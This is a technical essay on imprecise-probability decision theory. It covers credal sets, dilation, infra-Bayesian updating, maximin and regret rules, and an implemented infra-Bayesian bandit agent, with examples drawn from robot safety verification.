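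The trouble comes from allowing q to be below 1/2, because a "clear" reading then makes a car more likely under some distributions in the set and less likely under others. If the engineers can show that the sensor is right at least half the time, the interval still widens, but "clear" can no longer make a car more likely.

Defenders of credal sets argue that dilation is acceptable because learning that the coins match only *looks* irrelevant to how the fair coin landed. If p is 0.9, a match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads, and if p is 0.1, it is strong evidence of tails. A match is irrelevant only when p is exactly 1/2. Every distribution in the set gives the fair coin a 1/2 probability of heads because the coin is symmetric, but each has its own value of p. Correctly updating each distribution on a match therefore produces different probabilities of heads.

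The philosopher Roger White, whose 2010 paper revived the debate, objects that you know in advance what your later credence will be. According to the *reflection principle*, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. If every possible answer leads to an interval from 0 to 1, it seems you should have that interval already.

But each member of the set does satisfy the principle, since the average of p and 1 − p is 1/2. The two answers also lead to different sets, which have only the interval for one event in common. After a match, the bent coin certainly shows the same side as the fair one, and after a mismatch it certainly shows the other side.

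According to the encyclopedia, Hart and Titelbaum instead think the example feels strange because people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if" statement, even with exact probabilities. Gong and Meng see such results as a conflict between the assumptions built into an updating rule and the inexactness that the model allows. They also compare two alternative rules, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, and find that one can widen an interval while the other narrows it after the same observation.

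These replies explain why the wider interval can be a fair description of the evidence, but they don't help the person who would pay to avoid free information. Her problem is that, whatever she learns, she then makes a different choice from the one she would have planned.

### How conditioning reverses a plan

Ellsberg's urn shows the same problem without dilation. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is blue. If it is, you win £1. If it isn't, you bet on either red or green and win £1 if you are right.

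In advance, a plan to bet on green wins if the ball is green or blue, which has probability 2/3 in every possible urn. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or blue, which has probability 1 − t, or 1/3 if there are no blue balls. Betting on green is therefore the better plan when judged by lower expectations.

Now suppose you learn that the ball isn't blue, and you condition every member of the set on this. The probability of red is at least 1/3, but the probability of green can be as low as 0, because the urn may contain no green balls. So you switch to red, even though you had planned for both possible answers. The buyer in Epstein and Schneider's earlier example changed her mind in the same way.

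If blue pays nothing, the reversal disappears. Before the news, a bet on red then guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on green guarantees nothing, so red is better both before and after the news.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use this pair of problems in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* to show why no simple repair will work. Once you know that the ball isn't blue, both problems offer the same choice between £1 on red and £1 on green, so a rule that uses only the credal set and the observation must select the same bet in both. But the best plan in advance was to bet on green in the problem with a prize on blue and on red in the problem without one, so the rule must depart from the best plan in one of the problems.

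One such rule, *maximum likelihood updating*, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. After "not blue", only the urn without blue balls remains, so green has probability 2/3. The agent now keeps her plan when blue pays a prize, but abandons it when blue pays nothing.

An agent who wants to keep both plans therefore has to remember what she would have won on blue.

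### Affine measures and infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism stores this information together with each distribution. An *affine measure*, or a-measure, is a pair

(λμ, b),

where μ is a probability distribution, the scale λ is a number of at least 0, and the offset b is also at least 0. Its value for a payoff f is

λ E_μ[f] + b,

which is the expected payoff under μ, multiplied by λ, plus a fixed amount. An ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0.

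An *infradistribution* is a set H of a-measures, with the lower expectation

E̲_H[f] = min { λ E_μ[f] + b : (λμ, b) ∈ H }.

When there are finitely many outcomes, H must satisfy these conditions:

- H is non-empty, closed and convex, and its scales λ have an upper limit.
- If H contains (λμ, b), it also contains (λμ, b′) for every b′ larger than b.
- A payoff that is always 0 has lower expectation 0, and a payoff that is always 1 has lower expectation 1.

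Raising an offset never makes an a-measure worse for the agent, so the members added by the middle condition don't affect any bound. Including them all ensures that infradistributions with the same bounds are the same set. The *minimal points* of H are the a-measures whose offsets can't be lowered without leaving H, and they alone determine the bounds.

One can also forget the set and describe an infradistribution only by what it does to payoffs. Write h(f) for the lower expectation of f. Then h has four properties:

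- It is *monotone*, so a payoff that is at least as high in every outcome gets at least as high a value.
- It is *concave*, so a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values.
- A small change in payoffs changes h by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Ellsberg's urn shows why concavity is natural. A £1 ticket on green has a lower expectation of zero, and so does one on blue. But a half share in both tickets pays 50p if either colour is drawn, which is worth about 33p in every possible urn.

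Conversely, every function h with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which contains every a-measure whose value is at least h(f) for all payoffs f. This correspondence is called *Legendre–Fenchel duality*. One can recover a concave curve in the same way from the straight lines that lie on or above it, where a line's slope corresponds to λμ and its intercept to b. For a single probability distribution, h is linear, and the only real change here is that h may be concave.

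Credal sets are the infradistributions that also satisfy

h(af + c) = a h(f) + c  for every a ≥ 0 and every constant c.

Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution *crisp* if its lower expectation scales with the stakes and shifts by any constant added to every outcome. For example, doubling all the stakes doubles the lower expectation, and adding £5 to every outcome raises it by £5. The scaling property forces the offset b to be 0 at every minimal point, and the shift property forces the scale λ to be 1. A modeller can start with a crisp infradistribution, but updating generally produces scales and offsets that she can't remove.

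*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy, gives the original motivation for the offset. Because its notation is obsolete, Appel and Kosoy now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

### The infra-Bayesian update

The update has two steps. The first, the *raw update*, changes each a-measure separately. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, it is

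(λμ, b) ↦ (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 for every outcome still possible after the observation and 0 for every other outcome. The function g gives the utility of the agent's plan in each outcome, and μ(...) denotes an expected value under μ.

The term λμL keeps the probabilities of the outcomes that remain possible and deletes the rest. It doesn't rescale them to sum to 1, so a distribution that gave the observation a low probability ends up with a small total.

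The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected payoff from the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. The agent can no longer influence this amount, so the update adds it to the offset.

The other step, *normalisation*, restores the lower expectations of the constant payoffs 0 and 1 to 0 and 1. If the raw set gives these payoffs lower expectations m₀ and m₁, normalisation subtracts m₀ from every offset and then divides every scale and offset by m₁ − m₀. Since this treats all a-measures alike, it doesn't change which action is best.

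If the set contains only one distribution μ, the ruled-out outcomes add the same constant to the value of every action. Normalisation subtracts that constant and divides by μ(L), which leaves Bayes' rule. With several distributions, each has its own constant, so subtracting a single one can't remove the effect of g.

The function L can also take values between 0 and 1. For a range sensor that is wrong 2% of the time, the reading "clear" gives L = 0.98 where the road is clear and L = 0.02 where it isn't. If g stays the same, updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once.

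The rule keeps the agent to her plan because of one identity. Write f ★ g for the payoff that equals f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. Then

E̲[f ★ g] = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × E̲_new[f].

The left side is the value, before the observation, of a plan that leads to f after the observation. The right side is the value of f after the update, multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The values before and after the update therefore rank the available actions in the same order.

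For the urn with a prize on blue, the raw update turns the distribution with parameter t into an a-measure that puts weight 1/3 on red and weight t on green, with offset 2/3 − t. The bets are then worth:

- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − t) = 1 − t, which is at least 1/3;
- green: t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 for every t.

So the agent still bets on green, as planned. Here m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, so normalisation changes nothing.

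If blue pays nothing, the offset is 0. A bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on green is worth t, which can be as low as 0, so the agent bets on red both before and after the update. Normalisation divides these worst-case values by 1/3, which gives 1 for red and 0 for green.

The rule also helps the person with the 40 pence. Suppose she plans to swap it for the ticket whatever she hears, and then learns that the coins match. The offset is (1 − p)/2, the probability that the coins don't match and the fair one shows heads. Swapping is worth p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 50 pence whatever the value of p. Keeping the money is worth 20 pence plus the offset, which is only 20 pence in the worst case. She therefore swaps. The same calculation works after a mismatch, so she has no reason to pay to avoid learning whether the coins match.

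### Why the scale is not enough

One might hope to manage without offsets and let the scale record how well each distribution predicted the observation. Diffractor and Vanessa's example shows why this fails. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, with no probabilities between them:

- In COPY, she gets 1 if she names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
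- In REVERSE HEADS, she gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever she says. If it shows heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin shows tails, she should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it shows heads, the scales are equal, because both environments gave heads probability 1/2. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent without offsets is indifferent between them. But the tails branch would have contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

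| Answer when the coin shows heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

She should say "tails". She has more to lose in REVERSE HEADS, where the other branch yields less, so she protects herself against that environment.

If she had planned to say "heads" when the coin showed tails, the offset in COPY would be 0 instead of 0.5. The worst cases would then be 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so she should say "heads". Her best answer now therefore depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

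### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

Two Bayesians with the same prior who see the same evidence reach the same posterior, whatever their preferences. In infra-Bayesian updating, the posterior can also depend on preferences, and the urn example shows how strongly.

Two agents with the same credal set both observe "not blue", then value a bet that pays r on red and s on green, where r and s are between 0 and 1. The agent who would have won the prize on blue values the bet at r/3 + 2s/3, as if she knew that the urn had no blue balls. The agent who would have won nothing on blue values it at r, as if she knew that the ball was red.

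In general, the worst case tends to be a distribution that made the observation likely if the ruled-out outcomes would have yielded maximum utility, and one that made it unlikely if they would have yielded zero. An agent that wants to disregard the ruled-out branches should therefore usually treat them as if they would have yielded maximum utility. Setting g to 0 gives the most influence to the distributions that predicted the observation worst, even though it looks more neutral.

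This matters when reading a safety bound off an updated model, because the value of 1 for red doesn't mean that the ball is certainly red. An engineer who wants to know the probability of an accident given the latest sensor readings should still condition every member of the credal set. The resulting bound may be loose because of dilation, but it will be valid. The infra-Bayesian rule is instead for deciding how to continue a plan whose worst-case value was high from the start.

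Payoffs also affect how an agent learns which hypothesis is right. In infra-Bayesian learning, each hypothesis can be a whole set with its own prior weight. An observation multiplies that weight by m₁ − m₀, which replaces the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule and measures how much is still at stake. Suppose one hypothesis is Ellsberg's urn with t unknown, and the other is an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. Each starts with weight 1/2, and the agent observes that the ball drawn isn't blue. If blue pays nothing, the factor is 1/3 for the unknown urn and 2/3 for the known one, so the unknown urn's weight falls to 1/3. If blue pays the prize, the factors are 1 and 2/3, and the unknown urn's weight rises to 3/5.

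The factor can also be zero. Suppose the agent would win nothing on red or blue, and she learns that the ball is green. The unknown urn may contain no green balls, so m₀ and m₁ are both 0 and normalising would mean dividing by zero. If the unknown urn is her only hypothesis, she would then be indifferent between taking £1 and leaving it. This is consistent with her plan, since in advance she judged everything by an urn without green balls, but it is hardly sensible. If she also has the hypothesis that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, the unknown urn's weight drops to zero and she takes the money. Ordinary conditioning avoids this problem in the urn because it discards the distribution that gives green zero probability.

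The rule also requires the agent to know g, which means knowing what it would have done after every observation that didn't occur. In a long task, that can be most of the plan. An agent with enough compute to work out the whole plan in advance needs no update rule. The update helps when summarising the value of the other branches takes less computation than searching through them again.

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first program that uses the rule in reinforcement learning. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The raw update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. For the urn, the program would need to track only two a-measures, one for the case with no green balls and one for the case with no blue balls.

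### What economists do instead

Economists met the same conflict earlier. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) describe two common responses, restricting the model so that the conflict can't arise or accepting that people will be inconsistent.

Rectangular sets, which Epstein and Schneider recommend, are the best-known restriction. As in their buyer's case, a rectangular set makes ordinary conditioning consistent only by leaving out the known number of red balls. With a prize on blue, the plan to bet on green actually wins with probability 2/3, but its worst-case value under the rectangular set would be zero, so the agent would bet on red from the start.

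An agent who accepts inconsistency can keep the original set and condition every member. If she is naive, she plans to bet on green but then bets on red. If she foresees this, she treats her later self as someone else whose choices she has to predict. When there is a prize on blue, she knows she will bet on red, so the game is worth 33p to her in the worst case instead of 67p. She would pay up to 33p to commit herself to green. A designer can often build this commitment into a machine's policy, though a person may have no way to make it.

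Hanany and Klibanoff propose a third way, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions. Which ones she updates depends on the choice problem. In the urn with a prize on blue, she could keep the distributions with at least 30 green balls, so that green looks at least as good as red. Without the prize, she would keep those with at most 30.

Keeping only the urn with exactly 30 green balls in both cases doesn't, in general, remove the dependence on the problem. An adapted version of their counterexample adds a third option, which pays 60p whenever the ball isn't blue. In advance this option is worth 60p with the prize and 20p without it, so the best plans are still green with the prize, at 67p, and red without it, at 33p. To carry them out, she has to believe after "not blue" that green has probability at least 0.6 in the first problem and that red does in the second,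 and no single distribution satisfies both.

Their method is practical, at least for problems of moderate size. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for it that they describe as easy to implement, in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*. After each update, the agent still has an ordinary set of probability distributions, without scales or offsets. But the set may no longer contain the true distribution, because the rule discards distributions to protect a plan, not because the evidence counts against them. A verifier therefore can't use the smaller set to bound the current risk.

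The infra-Bayesian update most closely resembles a rule by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. After an observation, their rule ranks actions by the original value of a combined payoff, which is the action's payoff where the observation holds and the planned payoff elsewhere. That value is the left side of the identity above. Hanany and Klibanoff object that the rule lacks *closure*, meaning that an agent who fits one of the usual models of caution may no longer fit it after updating. Credal sets have this problem too, since the update gives them scales and offsets. Infradistributions form a larger family that solves the problem. Updating one yields another whenever normalisation is possible, so an agent can use the same rule for the next observation.

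## Choosing actions from worst-case values

An agent has to act on the bounds that a verifier only has to report. The robot's expected score for crossing the road lies between −1.2 and 6.3, and staying at the kerb scores 0. A robot that chooses the action with the highest lower expectation therefore stays, but under other decision rules it would cross, even with the same credal set.

### Maximin and its axioms

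The *maximin* rule chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. It is attractive for safety because, if the true distribution belongs to the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that lower expectation, and no other policy has a higher guarantee.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a different justification in 1989. They started from a person's choices and asked which patterns of choice maximin produces. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, restate their conditions as seven axioms about *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world:

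- *Completeness*: she can rank any two acts.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h.
- *Nontriviality*: she strictly prefers some act to another.
- *Monotonicity*: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, she likes f at least as much as g.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers f to g and g to h, then some lottery between f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
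- *Ambiguity aversion*: if she is indifferent between f and g, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.
- *Certainty independence*: mixing f and g in the same proportion with an act that pays the same in every state doesn't change which of them she prefers.

Her choices satisfy all seven exactly when she is a maximin chooser for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. Her choices determine that set uniquely.

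An expected utility maximiser satisfies a stronger form of the last axiom, in which the third act can be any act. Maximin violates this stronger form because the green and blue tickets in Ellsberg's urn hedge each other. Mixing the blue ticket with the green one gives a higher worst-case value than the blue ticket alone, while mixing the green ticket with itself changes nothing. A payment that is the same in every state provides no such hedge.

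Certainty independence is also what makes an infradistribution crisp. Economists have weakened it too. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, surveys two of the resulting rules, which rank an act with payoff f by

min { E_p[f] + c(p) }  or  min { E_p[f] / φ(p) },

where c(p) is a penalty, φ(p) is a number between 0 and 1, and the minimum runs over all distributions p. In infra-Bayesian terms, the first rule takes the minimum over affine measures with scale 1 and offset c(p), and the second over affine measures with scale 1/φ(p) and offset 0. Economists had therefore already used the scale and the offset separately, for reasons unrelated to updating.

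The theorem shows that a person who accepts the axioms acts as if she had some set, but it doesn't show that the set is the right one or that it fits her evidence.

### Two arms, several rules

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a slot machine with two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets both probabilities again each round, so earlier rounds don't help predict the next one.

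Maximin selects arm 2, whose worst-case expected payoff is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. The *Hurwicz rule* ranks acts by a weighted average of their worst and best expected values. It also selects arm 2, whatever the weights, because both ends of arm 2's interval are 0.1 higher than arm 1's.

The *unanimity rule* ranks one act above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. It can't rank these arms, because arm 1 is better when the probabilities for arms 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, and arm 2 is better when they are 0.3 and 0.8. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it permits both arms.

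These permissive rules are hard to object to, since few people would defend an act that does worse than another under every distribution they admit. But the rules can leave more than one arm, and a machine has to pull one. Hill describes a proposal to use unanimity where it gives an answer and maximin to complete the ranking. Unanimity can also break some of maximin's ties. If arms 1 and 2 could each pay with any probability from 0 to 1, and a third arm always paid half as much as arm 1, all three would have a lower expectation of zero. Unanimity rules out the third arm, provided arm 1 has some chance of paying.

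An agent using maximin can also choose an act that is not optimal under any distribution in the set. Suppose she can have a ticket that pays £1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, a ticket that pays £1 if it lands tails, or a certain 40p. She takes the 40p, although one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 50p whatever the bias. The conflict disappears if she can choose between the tickets by tossing a fair coin of her own, which guarantees her an expected 50p.

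*Minimax regret* compares the agent with someone better informed. Here, regret is the difference between the expected payoff of the better arm, at the true probabilities, and that of the agent's choice. Arm 1's regret is at most 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and arm 2's is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so arm 2 is the better single choice. But randomising does better still. If the agent pulls arm 2 with probability q, its largest regret is

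max { 0.5(1 − q), 0.3q },

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at q = 0.625. The largest regret is then 0.1875.

| Rule | Choice | What the agent can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Arm 2 | Expected payoff of at least 0.4 |
| Hurwicz, any weights | Arm 2 | The same |
| Unanimity | No ranking | – |
| E-admissibility | Either arm | – |
| Minimax regret, one arm only | Arm 2 | Regret of at most 0.3 |
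| Minimax regret with randomising | Arm 2 with probability 0.625 | Regret of at most 0.1875 |

Randomising lowers the guaranteed payoff to 0.3625. It also reduces regret only if the probabilities set by the mechanism cannot depend on which arm the agent pulls. If they can, the mechanism can favour the other arm every time, and the mixture's regret rises to 0.375. Arm 2 guarantees 0.4 in both cases.

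The rules often agree on arm 2 because its interval is higher. They disagree about the robot at the kerb. If the robot waits, its regret is 6.3 when p is 0.9, because it could have crossed. If it crosses, its regret is at most 1.2. Minimax regret therefore ranks crossing above waiting, as does averaging over a uniform prior, but maximin selects waiting. I think maximin is right when the negative score stands for an injury, because nobody should risk an injury to avoid being too careful. Minimax regret seems better when the score stands for a late delivery.

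### Weighted regret and specifications

Halpern and Leung measure regret in each state separately, against the act that turns out best in that state. For the two arms, this compares the agent with someone who knows which arms will pay in this round, not just how likely they are to pay. If the arms pay independently, the largest regret is 0.56 for arm 1 and 0.42 for arm 2, and the best mixture pulls arm 2 with probability 0.55. Both ways of measuring regret rank acts as expected utility does when there is a single distribution, but they can lead to different choices when there is a set of distributions. Anyone who states a regret bound therefore has to say which measure it uses.

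In one example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. One cupcake is broken if the stairs are low, and ten are broken if they are high. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box, then decide | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

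Under maximin the robot goes back, and under minimax regret it opens the box. Suppose we add a fourth option that doubles the gains and losses of continuing. The largest regret rises to 14,999 for opening the box but stays at 10,000 for continuing, so under minimax regret the robot should now continue. Its choice changes because of an option it doesn't take. This never happens under maximin, because an act's lower expectation doesn't depend on the alternatives.

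*Weighted regret* gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1, and multiplies each distribution's expected regret by its weight before taking the maximum. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its distribution gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 again.

Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, below the 4,999 for opening the box, so the robot continues. If it had only conditioned each distribution, both hypotheses would have kept their full weight, even after a report of 990 intact cupcakes.

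If one fixed distribution generates the observations, the weights concentrate on the members closest to it, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility. Halpern and Leung warn against updating the weights this way when the distribution may change. Such updating would therefore be wrong for the two arms above, because a hostile mechanism could build up a false record.

The rule also avoids the reversed plan in Ellsberg's urn without an offset. A prize on blue that is the same for bets on red and green adds no regret to either bet. With or without the prize, the expected regret is up to 2/3 for betting on red and 1/3 for betting on green, so the agent bets on green both before and after learning that the ball isn't blue.

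Dalrymple cited weighted regret in his 2024 thesis, in a passage on formal specifications. His example of a specification limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Checking this requires comparing what happens when the controller acts with what happens when it doesn't. He therefore lists regret calculations among the operations a specification language needs, alongside counterfactual queries, adversarial minimisation and probability bounds. However, as the cupcake example shows, a new option can raise a system's regret even if the system's behaviour stays the same, so a certificate of regret has to fix the list of alternatives. Doing nothing is a good comparison partly because it is a single, fixed alternative.

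### The first implemented agent

The agent that Aryal and colleagues presented in May 2026 uses maximin. It stores its beliefs as the extreme points of one infradistribution, which it builds from three kinds of component. A *singleton* holds one affine measure and represents a hypothesis without Knightian uncertainty. A *classical mixture* takes every possible combination of one affine measure from each of several infradistributions, and averages the measures in each combination using prior weights. A *Knightian mixture* is the union of several infradistributions and has no weights. Either kind of mixture can contain the other, so a modeller can assign probabilities to some unknowns and not to others.

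A classical mixture can also take more memory than a Knightian one. A Knightian mixture of ten sets with two points each has at most 20 points to store, while a classical mixture of the same sets can have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

To keep histories short, the program records only how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often the arm paid. In each round, the agent:

1. computes the lower expectation of every policy on a finite list, which includes randomised policies;
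2. picks the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it;
3. passes both the policy and the action to the environment;
4. updates and renormalises its affine measures on what it observes.

As a first check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single affine measure and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior. The two agents made identical choices in four test environments, as the theory predicts.

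On the two arms above, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one corner of the permitted region, and those certain that arm 1 was better had a worst-case regret of 0.5 per round, compared with 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on a prior that the intervals don't supply, though hardly anyone would choose a prior concentrated on one corner. Maximin also doesn't always minimise worst-case regret. It chose the arm with the smaller worst-case regret here, but for the robot at the kerb it chooses the option with the larger one.

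In their *trap bandit*, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull and runs of 100 rounds. All the agents have an ordinary prior over which arm gives rewards more often. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats whether it is risky as Knightian uncertainty. The "greedy" Bayesian always takes the action with the highest expected value.

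| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The Bayesian with the wrong prior has almost the same catastrophe rate, 0.645, when it explores by *Thompson sampling*, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.

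When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up reward in every run to avoid a rare catastrophe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100. The agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids that arm for the rest of the run, because in a risky world it would be the trap. At the reported rates, this prevents 1.5 catastrophes per 100 runs, which saves 1,500 points but loses about 3,900.

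The Bayesian run fails only if its prior is very wrong. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, the trap loses 10 points per pull on average, while the better-paying arm earns 0.4 more per pull. A greedy Bayesian therefore starts out cautious whenever its probability for "risky" is above 4%. A designer who knew nothing and set this probability at one half would have got much the same behaviour as the infra-Bayesian agent. Even a prior of 1% would have made the Bayesian cautious if the designer had set the penalty at 10,000 points instead of 1,000.

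The experiments are good evidence that the program works, but weaker evidence that anyone should prefer it. They come from a workshop paper on small problems without states, where the agent's actions don't affect the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues also report that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A stronger test would include Bayesian agents with moderate priors and a task in which no sensible prior gives the right behaviour.

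### Environments that respond to the policy

In most reinforcement learning, the environment responds to what the agent does. A *policy-dependent* environment also responds to what the agent would do in other situations. For example, a driver who has learned that the robot always waits for cars won't slow down for it, even on a day when the robot never has to wait.

The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the small sum is $1 and the large one $10. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is to take one box with probability p, and has accuracy α. It predicts "one box" with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 −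 α), so the agent's expected payoff is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The value changes by 10(2α − 1) − 1 per unit of p, so it increases with p exactly when the accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. With the traditional sums of $1,000 and $1 million, taking one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 0.5005.

*Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof that agents that learn the value of each action from experience can converge only to *ratifiable* policies, ones whose actions still look best once the environment has predicted them. When the predictor expects the agent to take one box, taking both looks $1 better, so taking one box isn't ratifiable and these agents can't converge to it.

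The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested because it compared whole policies and used a model in which the prediction depends on the policy. Worst-case reasoning contributed little to this result, since the agent had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and so had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that maximises expected utility over policies with the same model would do as well.

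### The Nirvana trick

Aryal and colleagues let the infradistribution change with the policy. Kosoy and Appel's theory can also describe such problems with a fixed set of ordinary environments, none of which depends on the policy. It treats the prediction as a Knightian unknown, with one environment for each possible prediction. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which they call *Nirvana*.

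For a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Environment that predicted one box | Environment that predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, no Nirvana | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, no Nirvana | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| One box, with Nirvana | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Both, with Nirvana | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Nature minimizes the agent's value, so it never picks an environment in which the agent would reach Nirvana. This leaves only the environment with the correct prediction, and the agent takes one box. The same scheme works for an imperfect predictor if each environment corresponds to a policy rather than to the predictor's guess. With an accuracy of 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.9 in the one-box environment, and the worst-case values are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

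The trick works only with worst-case evaluation. If the agent averages over the two environments with any positive weights, or uses the Hurwicz rule with any positive weight on the best case, both choices are worth infinity and the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent that looks only at the best case needs an infinite penalty for wrong predictions instead. Under maximin, that penalty would make every choice equally bad.

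The reward also has to be infinite, or at least enormous, because the agent may have only a small chance of contradicting the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one on seeing the large one full. In the environment where the predictor expects the agent to take both, the large box is empty. An agent that would leave the small box never sees a full large box there, so it can't contradict the prediction. Nature can pick that environment, and both policies are worth $1 in the worst case. If the large box is instead filled by accident with a tiny probability, the agent that would leave the small box has a chance of reaching Nirvana there. An infinite reward times a tiny probability is still infinite, so nature avoids that environment and the policy is worth about $10 again.

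Using the Nirvana trick in a safety model means assuming that others predict the agent correctly, apart from the errors the modeller includes. Suppose a driver brakes if she expects the robot to cross and holds her speed if she expects it to wait. With the trick, the worst case for a crossing robot is a driver who brakes, whereas without it the worst case is a driver who wrongly expects the robot to wait and hits it. Real drivers make this mistake, so a verifier that used the trick here could certify a dangerous robot.

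### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Hill discusses the common objection that maximin seems absurdly cautious. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in a completely unknown proportion. If the credal set includes every proportion, a bet on black has a lower expectation of zero. A maximin agent would then rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones.

The usual reply is that the set doesn't have to include every distribution that the evidence leaves open. If the probabilities of black in the agent's set range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent values the bet at 0.4 and prefers the unknown urn. In support of this reply, Hill reports a theorem that among maximin agents with the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when its set contains the other's. The amount of pessimism therefore depends on the set, and with a single distribution,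 maximin is the same as maximizing expected utility.

This works for someone explaining her own choices, but, as Hill also points out, if the set can be smaller because its owner tolerates more uncertainty, it no longer represents only what she believes. In climate policy, for example, experts are supposed to supply the facts and the public the values, and a set that mixes the two makes this division impossible. The problem is more serious for a safety certificate, because its guarantee depends on the true distribution being in the set. An engineer who narrows the interval for the robot's motor because the result looks too pessimistic loses that guarantee.

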